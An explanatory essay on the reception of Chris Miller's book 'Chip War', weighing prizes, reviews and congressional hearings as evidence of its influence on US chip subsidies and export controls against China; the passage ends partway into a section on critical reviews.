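# The reception and influence of Chris Miller's "Chip War"

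## The book's argument and its timing

*Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology* is a history of the semiconductor industry by the economic historian Chris Miller. A semiconductor, or chip, is a piece of silicon with many tiny electronic switches that store or process data. Miller follows the people and companies who learned to make chips from the 1950s on, and the governments that came to treat chips as a source of military and economic power. Scribner published the book on 4 October 2022. It won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award, and people often describe it as widely read in Washington.

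President Joe Biden signed a law subsidising chip factories in the United States eight weeks before the book was published. Three days after publication, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines for making them. Because the dates are so close, praise from critics and readership among people in power can easily be mistaken for evidence that the book changed policy. The subsidy law, at least, was signed too early for the published book to have influenced it.

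### From missiles to Taiwan

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which advises Congress, lists Miller as a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative Washington think tank. Miller's earlier books were about Russia, and the Cold War arms race led him to chips. In *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?*, an interview with the website EconoFact, Miller (2022) described the puzzle that the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and launch the first satellite but never mastered computing power, and so fell behind militarily.

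The chip industry's own history also starts with weapons. The first large order for chips was for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the second was for the Minuteman II nuclear missile's. The Pentagon wanted computers small enough to fit in a missile's nose, and it paid for them when most chips had military uses.

Production began to leave the United States almost at once. In a book talk for the Carnegie Council (2023), Miller dated the first chip to 1958 and the first offshore assembly plant, in Hong Kong, to 1963. Assembly moved for low wages, because workers then attached the wires by hand. Wages do not explain why chip manufacture itself followed later, since machines account for around 70% of the lifetime cost of an advanced plant and cost the same everywhere. Miller attributes the later move to Taiwan and South Korea taxing capital investment lightly and having companies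 willing to bet enormous sums on it, while American firms found that designing chips was about as profitable and needed far less money up front.

The Soviet Union and Japan both tried to catch up with the United States. The Soviet Union relied on spying and copying, which is close to hopeless in this industry because computing power doubles roughly every two years. A country ten years behind is therefore five doublings behind, or a factor of 32. Japan did much better, and in the 1980s its firms outsold the Americans in memory chips before Korean competitors and a recovering Silicon Valley overtook them.

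Parts of the resulting supply chain depend on very few companies. Taiwan's TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in 1987, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. It makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processor chips. To make them, it needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only seller of equipment for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print chip patterns. The machines took three or four decades to develop and cost about $150 million each.

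A step like this is a choke point because one or a few firms control it, so a government with power over those firms can cut others off. Washington has much of this power even over foreign companies, because most of them rely on American software or tools. China spends as much on imported chips as on imported oil, and buys the chips almost entirely from the United States and its allies. Miller therefore argues that the United States and its allies can hold China back, but that the same concentration leaves everyone, including China, exposed to a war over Taiwan. In *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Miller said that losing Taiwan's chips would be the worst disruption to manufacturing since the Great Depression. He was not confident that this prospect would keep the peace, since Germany had wrongly bet that the gas trade would make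 Russia peaceful.

Miller told the Carnegie audience that the phrase "weaponized interdependence" comes from political scientists. The book uses it to describe turning supply chains against the countries that depend on them. Kirkus Reviews (2022) noted that Miller makes no clear policy proposals, only an implicit plea to officials to recognise the danger and act. He does not specify, for example, which machines officials should put on a control list.

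### The two policies

The CHIPS and Science Act pays companies to make chips in the United States. Miller told Tufts Now (2022) that the country had about a third of world fabrication capacity in 1990. By 2020 its share was 12%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations*. The Act allocates $39 billion to factories and billions more to research and training (Thomas, *A Semiconductor Strategy for the United States*, 2022). It also gives a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants (White House, *One Year after the CHIPS and Science Act*). Companies that take the money accept limits on what they may then build in China. Biden signed the Act on 9 August 2022, and a White House fact sheet from the same day, *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains* (2022), lists nearly $50 billion of investment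 that companies had announced that week. Congress had already created the semiconductor programmes in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The 2022 bill provided $52.7 billion to carry them out, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary.

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the October 2022 controls, which require licences for powerful chips of the kind that run artificial intelligence and supercomputers. They also restrict equipment for Chinese plants that make processor chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, with similar thresholds for two kinds of memory chip. The Commerce Department presumes that it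 will refuse a licence if the plant is Chinese-owned, and decides case by case if a multinational owns it. Americans also need a licence to give such plants any help. The rules cover many chips made outside the United States too, because practically every high-end chip has some American technology behind it, as the law-journal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability* explains.

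Miller described the change in *What the US Just Did to China's Semiconductor Industry*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (Weisenthal and Alloway, 2022). In September 2022, he said, China could not buy the most advanced machines, and certain named firms, above all Huawei, could not buy much else. In October the ban on machines widened to include equipment one to three generations behind the most advanced.

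### What was already under way

American officials had used a choke point against China's chip industry three years before *Chip War* was published. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) says the effort began in 2018, after the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The Americans first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could have required a licence if American components made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that the components fell short, so they lobbied the Dutch government instead. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019, and during Rutte's visit to the White House on 18 July officials shared an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology.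 The Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence, which had expired on 30 June.

In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee that many people now regard the EUV ban as the most important choke point keeping China from leading-edge chips. Ball also recalled that in 2019 few people outside the industry and its close observers knew about EUV machines. The officials who acted on them evidently learned what they needed without a popular book like *Chip War*.

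While the CHIPS programmes were still unfunded, an analyst from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, testified to a House subcommittee about America's advantages across the chip supply chain and the use of export controls to protect them.

Signs of the October controls appeared through most of 2022. The Commerce Department sent letters to three American toolmakers, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, forbidding unlicensed sales to advanced Chinese plants. In July Reuters reported that the administration was discussing a wider ban on tools, and Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez told Congress about a review of China controls. In August the department sent letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. On 12 September *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported that the department planned to turn the letters into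 general rules the following month, which it did. The article also used the book's vocabulary, quoting Jim Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that officials had "discovered that chips are a choke point".

Four days later, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, announced that the longstanding US goal of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf, in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, called the speech a "transformational document". *Chip War* went on sale 18 days after the speech.

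### What the dates rule out, and what they don't

"Chip War" could not have caused the 2019 EUV decision or the CHIPS Act, because both came before officials could read the book. It could not have caused the October controls either. They came out on the Friday after the book's publication on Tuesday, which was too little time to write such complex rules, and Reuters had described their outline three weeks earlier.

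An official could have read an advance copy of the book in the summer of 2022. Kirkus Reviews posted its review on 29 July, and EconoFact's interviewer had also read the book before it came out. But by July the tool ban was already under discussion and Estevez's review was public, so an early reader in the Commerce Department would have been joining a debate that colleagues had been having for some time.

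Miller did not mention his book when he explained the origins of the controls and the CHIPS Act. He told Weisenthal and Alloway that the timing of the controls somewhat surprised him, and guessed that the administration had worked on them for two years. He traced the underlying worry at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council back to the late Obama years. He attributed the CHIPS Act to Covid, saying that chip shortages had made the subject feel real to ordinary people and that he doubted the Act would otherwise have passed as it did. (Miller thinks politicians misread the shortages, which came from a surge in demand while output was rising.) His account carries some weight because an author promoting a new book has a reason to hint at its influence.

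Miller was already writing about chip policy before *Chip War* came out in October 2022, and the best test of whether he influenced officials earlier is a report from March 2021, when the supply-chain debate was young. *Labs over Fabs* (Crichton, Miller and Schneider, 2021) urged the government to put its money into research, training and open chip designs. It called bringing most production home unrealistic and said that the tens of billions this would cost were better spent elsewhere. Congress did not follow that advice and put the largest share of the CHIPS Act's funding into factories. The Act also funds research, and Miller told Tufts Now when it was signed that this part might matter most in the long run.

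The second candidate fits the policy far better but came far too late. On 19 September 2022, a week after Reuters reported the plan and 18 days before the rules came out, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Miller's report on industrial policy for chips. *Rewire* (2022) contains the proposals that *Chip War* lacks, including tighter controls on choke-point technologies and on chipmaking equipment, down to its component parts. Miller may have made the same points to officials in private much earlier, as think-tank authors do, but there is no public evidence of it. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the Commerce Department's announcement mentions him, though this is weak evidence against his influence because officials seldom credit outside experts in such texts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an obvious place for Miller to have made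 his case, noted in April 2026 that he had never testified before it.

None of this applies to what happened after 4 October 2022. The government still had to distribute the CHIPS money, defend the controls to allies and industry, and decide whether to tighten them. Ball was still listing gaps in the controls in late 2025. The book could have changed some of those later decisions. It could also have given officials the history and comparisons they used to explain the earlier ones. That would be influence on framing, which means changing how people describe a problem, whether or not any decision changes.

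The hardcover of *Chip War* ends before the October 2022 export controls, as the economist Barry Eichengreen pointed out in his review. For the paperback, Miller added new material titled "America's Chip Comeback", on the CHIPS Act, the export controls and the effort to get allies to cooperate. Readers who remember the book for explaining the controls may well be remembering pages that Miller wrote in response to them.

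## Prizes, press reviews and readers outside government

*Chip War* won its best-known prize, the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award, two months after the hardcover went on sale. The newspaper has run the award since 2005. According to The Bookseller, a British book trade magazine, the £30,000 prize goes to the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Roula Khalaf, who edits the Financial Times and chaired the judges, hosted the ceremony at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London on 5 December 2022.

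### How the judges chose

Andrew Hill, the journalist who organises the award, explained the process that October in *The Best Business Books of 2022*, an interview with Sophie Roell for the website Five Books. Hill and his colleagues draw up a longlist of books published between one mid-November and the next. The judges cut the list to six and then pick the winner. They define "business book" loosely, and past finalists include biographies, histories and investigations. They also have to consider whether a book will last, which Hill called "almost impossible" to work out.

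Bloomberg journalists wrote two of the other five books on the 2022 shortlist: *Dead in the Water*, by Matthew Campbell and Kit Chellel, about a shipping fraud, and *Influence Empire*, by Lulu Chen, about the Chinese technology company Tencent. Two more were broad works by academics, Gary Gerstle's *The Rise and Fall of the Neoliberal Order* and Helen Thompson's *Disorder*, which is about energy and politics. The last was *The Power Law*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of venture capital.

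The final discussion came down to Miller and Mallaby, who had won in 2016 with a biography of Alan Greenspan. It was one of the tightest contests in the award's history, according to *Chris Miller’s ‘Chip War’ named Financial Times Business Book of the Year*, a notice from Worldwide Speakers Group, the agency that books Miller's talks. Mallaby's book also covers Gordon Moore and the other engineers behind Intel. The award is the most quoted credential of *Chip War*, but a slight shift in the judges' views would have given it to Mallaby.

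Khalaf called the fight over semiconductors one of the biggest economic and business stories of the time, praised the book's characters and twists, and said it was "a must-read for every business leader and policymaker". Her recommendation doesn't show whether any policymakers read it. On 6 December, the day after the ceremony, President Biden visited the site in Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC was building a chip plant. The timing was a coincidence, but the visit gives an idea of how prominent the subject had become.

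### Later honours

In 2023 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank whose members include many present and former officials, gave Miller the gold medal of its Arthur Ross Book Award. Susan Shirk's *Overreach*, a book about China's foreign policy, took the silver. According to the Council's *Arthur Ross Book Award* page, a book can win by offering new information that changes how people understand events, a new way of analysing an issue, or ideas that help solve a foreign policy problem. The jury includes Council members but decides independently of the institution. Its chair, Gideon Rose, said in the announcement, *“Chip War,” an Analysis of the Geopolitics of Critical Technology*, that Miller had made the contest over digital infrastructure "accessible, exciting, and fascinating". He was praising the writing, and his comment doesn't show which of the three criteria the jury thought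 the book met.

The Association of American Publishers, the industry's trade body, gives the PROSE awards for scholarly publishing. *Chip War* won the 2023 category for outstanding work by a trade publisher, meaning one that sells mainly to general readers. The association (2023) reported that 25 judges chose 40 category winners from 540 entries. Four books then received a higher award for excellence. *Chip War* was not among them, but its publisher, Scribner, won one for Siddhartha Mukherjee's *The Song of the Cell*.

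The 2024 prize from the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, comes closest to a verdict on Miller's work as history. According to the IEEE History Center's *IEEE William and Joyce Middleton Electrical Engineering History Award*, the winner must show "exceptional scholarship" and reach a broad public, and the association may withhold the award if it finds no suitable book. The committee was therefore supposed to judge the research in *Chip War*, but it is hard to tell how closely it did so, because the IEEE History Center's newsletter (2024) announced the choice with a one-sentence summary and no reasons. (The newsletter puts the prize at $2,000, while the award's page says $2,500.) Earlier winners include Walter Isaacson's *The Innovators*, another popular history.

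Miller was also on the shortlist for the Lionel Gelber Prize, for books on international affairs. The New Yorker and The Economist put *Chip War* on their lists of the best books of 2022, and Foreign Affairs, which reviewed it in 2023, put it on that year's list. Barnes & Noble sells it as one of Barack Obama's favourites of 2023. These honours are less independent of one another than they look. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations publishes Foreign Affairs, and judges and list-makers read the same reviews.

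### Buyers, chief executives and a film

Miller, on his website's *Bio* page, and the publisher both call *Chip War* a New York Times bestseller. The newspaper ranks books by weekly sales, so a place on the list means that a book sold well for at least a short time, but it doesn't show how many copies it sold in total. The publisher advertises the bestseller status without giving a sales figure.

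The evidence is better for one group of readers, the heads of America's largest companies. In July 2023 Gordon and Murray reported in *What are Fortune 500 CEOs reading* that these executives cited *Chip War* as a favourite more often than any other title. Fortune magazine had surveyed them that spring and, according to Miller's publisher, asked for the best book they had read in the past year. Fortune's headline mistakenly called the book "Chip Wars" and listed it with *CEO Excellence* and the Bible.

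The Bible's presence suggests that executives could name any book. When answers are that scattered, a title can come first with only a handful of mentions, so the result doesn't mean that most chief executives had read Miller. The result does fit the circumstances, since many of their companies had just been through the chip shortage and the book had won a business newspaper's prize a few months before. Some executives probably read it because of the prize, in which case the survey and the prize aren't fully independent signs of the book's appeal.

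Interest in *Chip War* has lasted longer than it does for most topical books. In November 2026 Memory and Protozoa, the production company of the film director Darren Aronofsky, announced that they would turn the book into a feature documentary. Theo Anthony, who made *Rat Film* (2016) and *All Light, Everywhere* (2021), will direct it. The latter won a special jury award at the Sundance festival for experimentation in nonfiction. Anthony is an unusual choice for a business history, which suggests that the producers want more than a straightforward explanation of supply chains. The planned film also gives some vindication to the Financial Times judges, who had to guess in 2022 whether people would still care about the book years later.

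### What reviewers liked

Several reviewers compared the book to a thriller. In her New York Times review, *The global might of the tiny chip*, Virginia Heffernan called it "not a polemic" but "a non-fiction thriller", and thought that if any book could make general readers understand the silicon age, this was it. Prospect's *The world that semiconductors made* (2022) made the same comparison and called it one of the best technology books of recent years. Tim Stevens also compared it to a thriller in *Small Yet Mighty*, his review for the Literary Review.

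Much of this is due to the people in Miller's account. Heffernan enjoyed the story of William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious as a eugenicist. Shockley opened a company in Mountain View, California, in part to be near his elderly mother in Palo Alto, which is one reason the industry grew up there. Heffernan also singled out a 1962 scene in which the French president, Charles de Gaulle, is dismissive of a transistor radio, a gift from Japan's prime minister. Prospect liked the spies and the FBI sting operations, and noted that Miller gives space to the people who made factories work as well as to the scientists.

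Reviewers also commonly praised Miller for making a hard subject clear. John Lanchester wrote in the London Review of Books that readers wouldn't find a better guide to how chips came to be in everything. Most of his long essay retells the book, including the example of the Thanh Hóa Bridge in North Vietnam, which Miller uses to show why computing power matters in war. American aircraft dropped 638 bombs on the bridge in 1965, and all of them missed. In 1972 they destroyed it with the same kind of bombs, now fitted with Texas Instruments chips.

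Miller explains just as concretely why nobody has managed to copy ASML's machines, so readers can see what makes them a choke point. To make extreme-ultraviolet light, the machine sends a drop of tin thirty millionths of a metre wide through a vacuum at around 200 miles per hour. A laser hits the drop once to warm it and again to blast it into a plasma at about half a million degrees. The machine has to do this 50,000 times a second, and the laser alone has 457,329 parts.

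Some readers knew very little about the chip industry before reading the book. Roell, who edits a website about books, told Hill that *Chip War* may have been the first place Roell came across the name TSMC. Hill replied with the familiar line that ASML is the most important company nobody has heard of. This is modest evidence that the book gave educated outsiders the names of the companies at the industry's choke points.

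Miller's publisher quotes the Financial Times as saying that the book "could not be better timed", and The Economist as recommending it as "a fine place to start". Publishers choose the most flattering lines from reviews, though The Economist's is fairly restrained. The endorsements printed alongside them count for less because publishers solicit them, often from people the author knows. Niall Ferguson, who called the book "indispensable", founded Greenmantle, the consultancy where Miller is a director. Margaret O'Mara's praise for its "extraordinary breadth" deserves more attention because she has written a history of Silicon Valley.

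The good timing owed a lot to the US government. Stevens opened with the October 2022 controls and presented them as the latest exchange in the struggle Miller describes. Hill, speaking two weeks after they came out, brought up that day's news about Chinese chipmakers losing access to tools. Lanchester quoted a passage near the end of the hardcover, where Miller predicts that the Chinese military will buy much of its computing power from Silicon Valley unless American export restrictions change significantly. The October controls put the passage out of date almost at once, but it still made Miller look like the person who had seen what mattered. In these reviews, policy plainly influenced the book's reception, because the controls gave people a reason to read it and editors a reason to review it.

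### What reviewers took from it

The book's admirers drew different conclusions from it. Kirkus Reviews read it as a plea to American officials to act. Heffernan thought Taiwan's close collaboration with the democratic world showed that globalism was far from dead. Hill warned that everyone would lose if each country tried to make its own chips. Monthly Review, a socialist magazine, agreed that the book deserved the praise it had received from "almost all corners", including think tanks and the military, and used ASML to argue that we live in an age of monopoly capital. Stevens observed that Miller, as a historian, was not necessarily trying to provide answers, and expected the book to do well in policy circles. Miller's restraint probably helped the book please so many different people, but it also means that an official could admire *Chip War* and come away favouring almost any chip policy.

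The praise also did not depend on anyone checking the facts. Hill told Roell that 92% of the world's semiconductors come from Taiwan, which is roughly right for the most advanced processors but far too high for chips in general. Heffernan gives Taiwan 41%. The mistake was Hill's, not Miller's, and was made in conversation, but Hill organised the award and had written about chip policy. A newspaper reviewer with a week and a thousand words can judge whether a book is clear, gripping and relevant, but can't easily test its account of Soviet espionage or Japanese memory chips. Specialists have since raised doubts about the history that these reviewers did not. Reviewers and prize juries are even less concerned with finding out whether officials did anything differently after reading the book.

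## Evidence that policymakers read the book and used it

People who say that Washington's policymakers read *Chip War* rarely name any of them. Kane writes in *Where to Start with Chris Miller*, a guide on a book-recommendation website, that US government officials have cited the book as essential reading, but doesn't name them or say when they did so. Other versions of the claim come from publishers, event hosts and think tanks, which have a professional interest in the book reaching important readers.

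Five members of Congress mentioned the book at a hearing in June 2024, and a member of a commission that advises Congress did so in April 2026. The claim that policymakers read and used the book therefore has more support than most people who repeat it seem to know, though none of the six credited the book with a decision.

### Readers close to government

Think-tank staff write for officials and sometimes become officials, so their enthusiasm is a reasonable first clue that policymakers read the book. In *Microchips Are the New Oil With Chris Miller* (2023), a podcast from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, co-host Jackie Whisman introduced the book as a favourite of its analysts. A contributor to the Lowy Institute's *Fix chipping* recommended it to Australian readers as a standout in foreign policy writing.

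In *Chip War, Cold War*, a commentary for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Soliman (2023) called Miller's account "relatable" for politicians and policymakers. This is a judgement about whom the book suits. The institute was also due to host a talk by Miller two days later. Soliman grouped *Chip War* with Elbridge Colby's *The Strategy of Denial* and Jacob Helberg's *The Wires of War*. Colby and Helberg later took senior posts in the second Trump administration, where they could affect policy far more directly than by writing a book.

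The Council on Foreign Relations presented Miller with its Arthur Ross award before 120 to 140 people in the room and another 200 online. The council's president, Michael Froman, had been President Obama's trade representative. The award's founder had believed that books could drive American foreign policy, but Gideon Rose, the jury's chair, told the audience that few people still shared this confidence.

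The David Sacks who interviewed Miller earlier for the Council on Foreign Relations is an analyst there, not the venture capitalist of the same name who later advised President Trump on artificial intelligence.

Barack Obama is the most powerful person known to have recommended the book. According to The Bookseller's *Obama shares favourite reads of 2023 including Harding and Labatut* (2023), he put it on a list of 15 favourites that December, almost seven years after he left office. Miller dates the government's worry about Chinese chips to the late Obama years, so Obama may already have known about the problem from his time in the White House.

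Brennan Gallagher, a US Air Force major then on the commander's staff at the headquarters for American air forces in Europe and Africa, reviewed the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in October 2023. He started from the Weinberger Doctrine, which says that the United States should commit forces only for vital national interests, and asked whether defending Taiwan would qualify. Arguments for defending Taiwan usually appeal to democracy, but Gallagher found a different one in Miller's book: the United States depends on Taiwan's most advanced chips and can't quickly build the capacity to replace them.

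Gallagher recommended the book to decision-makers in the armed forces, while noting that Miller writes mainly from an American perspective. His review is a clear example of influence on framing, since the book gave a serving officer a new reason to support an existing commitment to defend Taiwan. Gallagher pointed out that President Biden had already said he would use force to defend the island.

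### Invitations from the powerful

In February 2023 Dan Crenshaw, then a Republican congressman from Texas, interviewed Miller for the podcast Hold These Truths with Dan Crenshaw (2023). They discussed how Taiwan became the centre of chipmaking and what the United States would have to do to catch up. The episode's description misnames the book "Chip Wars" and doesn't mention whether Crenshaw had read it. He could have prepared from notes, so the interview doesn't show that he had.

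On 16 March 2023 Miller appeared in Taipei with Morris Chang, the retired founder of TSMC and a main character in *Chip War*. Chang said he supported the American effort to slow China's chipmaking, that globalisation was "dead" and that free trade was in danger, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. chip ban on China to affect global industry* (2023). He also warned that the restrictions would make chips more expensive to manufacture.

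Miller said that companies in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea had caught up by buying the best tools and components on the world market and selling their chips worldwide. The controls had stopped Chinese companies from doing the same, he said, and more money alone would not change that.

The event shows that, within six months of publication, Miller was a suitable partner for a public conversation with Chang, the most famous person in the industry. Chang's support for the controls should not be credited to the book, since he had built the company at the centre of the dispute and would have understood it without Miller's help.

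### Five members of Congress

The best evidence that policymakers read *Chip War* is *From High Tech to Heavy Steel* (2024), the transcript of a hearing that the House Select Committee on the CCP held on 26 June 2024 about Chinese competition in chips, ships and drones. Miller was one of three witnesses, and five of the fifteen committee members who spoke mentioned the book.

The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called *Chip War* an "exceptional book". He said that Americans had invented semiconductors, the Soviets had copied them and others had undercut the Americans on price, but as Miller had documented, nobody had ever been rewarded for betting against America. This is a fair, if rather optimistic, summary of the book's chapters on the Soviet Union and Japan, so Moolenaar, or whoever drafted his statement, evidently knew something of its contents.

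Two other Republicans praised the book. Ben Cline told Miller, "I enjoyed your book very much," the clearest statement from any of the five that he had read it. Rob Wittman called it "spot-on" and then raised China's control of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips. Miller had mentioned both in his opening remarks less than an hour earlier, so Wittman may well have been responding to the testimony rather than the book.

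The two Democrats mainly used the book's title. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that competition over chips was so intense that Miller had written a book called *Chip War*, then described what China wanted to do to "win this war". Ritchie Torres praised the Biden administration for changing the course of the "semiconductor arms race or what Mr. Miller calls 'The Chip War'". He considered the CHIPS Act and the export controls game changers, and credited Biden and a bipartisan consensus in Congress with the change in American policy.

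Compliments to a witness are easy to give, and none of the five members said that the book had changed a vote or a bill. But members of both parties chose to bring up a 20-month-old book at a hearing that was only partly about chips, though ten of their colleagues did not mention it. It is reasonable to conclude that *Chip War* was well known on this committee, which works on China full time. The hearing is much weaker evidence about the rest of Congress, and it is no evidence about the Commerce Department officials who write export controls.

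Several members also had sources of their own. Andy Barr had toured chip facilities in Taiwan and asked TSMC's chairman what an invasion would do to the company. The chairman replied that it would take TSMC down "instantaneously". Haley Stevens said she had played a key role in the CHIPS Act. Seth Moulton often told people that America shouldn't want all of the most advanced chipmaking to move home, because Taiwan's plants help deter a war.

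### The author's testimony

Miller's testimony may have mattered more than the book. He spoke about "foundational" chips, the older, simpler chips that control car windows and airbags. A modern car can contain a thousand chips, nearly all of them foundational, and weapons also depend on foundational chips. China was investing more in making them than any other country.

Miller saw two dangers in this. American companies would build less for fear that subsidised Chinese competitors would make new plants unprofitable, and he said investors were already pressing chief executives to cut spending for this reason. American manufacturers would then depend on Chinese chips, which Beijing could withhold, as it was already doing with some chipmaking materials.

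Darin LaHood cited a comparison in Miller's written testimony between China's chip subsidies and its earlier campaigns to dominate solar panels and electric-vehicle batteries. He said members of Congress rarely distinguish older chips from advanced ones, and asked whether they should. Miller said yes, because denying China technology could work for advanced chips, where the United States and its allies were far ahead, but would achieve less for older chips, where China was often close to the best in the world.

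For these chips, Miller suggested trade measures, limits on Chinese components in critical systems, and restrictions on particular Chinese companies. He wanted the government to phase them in because American factories were already using Chinese chips. A congressman's question about how policy should treat two kinds of product, rather than the compliments about his book, prompted Miller to distinguish between them and offer these options. Outside experts usually get a chance to influence laws by answering such questions, although a useful answer at a hearing is still far from becoming law.

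*Chip War* presumably helped Miller get the invitation, since several members mentioned it when introducing him. If his advice later affected a decision, the book would deserve some indirect credit. But his advice went well beyond *Chip War*, and an official could have followed it without having read the book.

The committee's preferred metaphor at this hearing came from its chairman, Moolenaar. His opening statement explained China's methods in all three industries as the "Huawei playbook": choose a national champion, subsidise it, undercut foreign rivals and exploit the resulting dependence. Miller went along with the metaphor when Wittman asked about minerals, replying that China had used the "exact same playbook" there, though the word is common enough that he might have used it anyway.

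### What a commissioner remembered

Miller first testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April 2026, at a hearing on China's acquisition of data. He spoke about cars. Modern cars carry cameras, microphones and location sensors, he said, so a foreign government with access to their data could use them for spying, and one that controlled their software could stop the cars or damage their batteries. The Commerce Department's power to keep risky foreign technology out of American products then rested on an executive order, and Miller asked Congress to write it into law. By this time he was an authority on technology and China generally, not only a historian of chips.

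In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), *Chip War* came up near the end, when the panel was discussing how to make ordinary people care about data. Commissioner Chris Slevin recalled that a small community of national security professionals, and perhaps a few readers of The Wall Street Journal, had understood America's dependence on Taiwan for chips. In Slevin's view, carmakers made the problem real to everyone else when they furloughed workers in 2020.

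Asked in effect what had made people pay attention to chips, Slevin first mentioned idle car workers. Slevin was "appreciating" Miller's book at the time, with Miller in the room, so it would have been easy and polite to give the book more credit. Slevin's explanation agrees with Miller's own view that the chip shortage got the CHIPS Act through Congress. It also leaves less room for *Chip War* to have influenced Washington, because the professionals who worked on chip policy already understood the problem. But Slevin was talking about a time before the book existed, so the remark doesn't rule out influence on later decisions.

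### The H200 decision

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Miller published an article arguing that giving China access to advanced chips endangered national security and the American AI industry. *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* (2025), a summary from his speakers' agency, describes a year of argument inside the administration. One camp wanted tighter controls for security, while the other wanted looser ones so that American chipmakers could keep their market share.

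By then Miller had won the Financial Times prize and praise from both parties in Congress, but the president still chose a policy that Miller considered dangerous. This is an imperfect test of Miller's influence, because the article responded to a decision that Trump had already made. Miller's admirers on the select committee also could not overrule that decision themselves, since the executive branch decides what exporters may sell unless Congress passes a law.

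Andrew Lohn, of the Georgetown centre CSET, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the AI chips that the looser rules made available. He said this was because the Chinese government wanted to support its own chipmakers and avoid relying on American technology.

The dispute also shows that officials can accept all of the book's framing and still disagree about export controls. Miller describes China's dependence on foreign chips as a source of American power. At the 2024 hearing he told Moulton that this dependence would make it hard for China to fight a war, and that it would shrink as China built more plants of its own. Someone who wants strict controls can conclude that Washington should use its power while it has it, but someone who wants to sell the H200 can reply that sales keep Chinese customers dependent for longer.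 Miller himself is firmly on the side of control in this case.

### What would count as proof

Proving that *Chip War* directly influenced a decision would require records or testimony from the people who made it. The best evidence would be a draft rule or bill that changed after an official read the book, and a memo or email giving the book as the reason. A former official could also explain in a memoir or interview what they would have decided without the book. The most likely places to find such records are the files on how the government distributed the CHIPS Act money and revised the export controls after October 2022.

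A simpler method is to compare a book's recommendations with the law, but that won't work well for a book without clear policy proposals. An official might still have acted on the book's general warning, but only the official's own account or papers would reveal it.

The closest connection between the book and a particular piece of legislation is an article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. *Chipping Away China Semiconductor Threats US Military* supported an amendment by Senators John Cornyn and Chuck Schumer to stop the American military from buying chips from companies that work with the Chinese Communist Party, and it cited Miller for the idea that "we are living in a 'Chip War'". Congress passed a version of the ban in December 2022, two months after the book came out. But Cornyn and Schumer had proposed the amendment before the article appeared, and the article used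 only the book's title and Miller's authority as a professor.

Influence on framing would be easier to prove, because speeches and hearings are public. A researcher could compare how the same officials talked about chips before and after October 2022. Common phrases would not be enough, because some predate the book. An analyst spoke to Reuters about "choke points" in September 2022, and Fred Warshofsky published *The Chip War*, a book about competition with Japan, in 1989. More distinctive material, such as the story of the Thanh Hóa Bridge, would be better evidence. If officials who had never mentioned the bridge began using it to explain why chips matter in war, they would probably have got it from Miller or from someone who had read him.

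By this standard, Torres and Moolenaar provide real but small pieces of evidence. Each named Miller as the source of a label or a lesson, but neither said that he had seen the subject differently before. The journalist Ezra Klein did say so when he interviewed Miller for his podcast. In WWSG's transcript, *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, Klein says he didn't really understand why semiconductors can be controlled until he read *Chip War*. Klein had no power over export controls, but a similar admission from someone who did would be stronger evidence than all five compliments from the select committee.

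## What critical reviewers objected to

The toughest critics of *Chip War* already knew the chip industry or one of the countries in the story, unlike Ezra Klein and most newspaper reviewers, who read the book to learn about an industry they hardly knew. Most of these critics enjoyed the book, and they objected less to what Miller says than to what he leaves out. Some of the omissions matter for policy, because an official who learned the history of chips from Miller would miss the same things.

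### Missing economics

The most thorough criticism comes from Kenneth Flamm (2024), an economist at MIT and the University of Texas, in the *Journal of Economic History*. He finds that the book mentions Europe and South Korea only in occasional asides and covers little about American chip companies other than Fairchild and its successor, Intel. IBM appears mainly when it transfers its technology to others.

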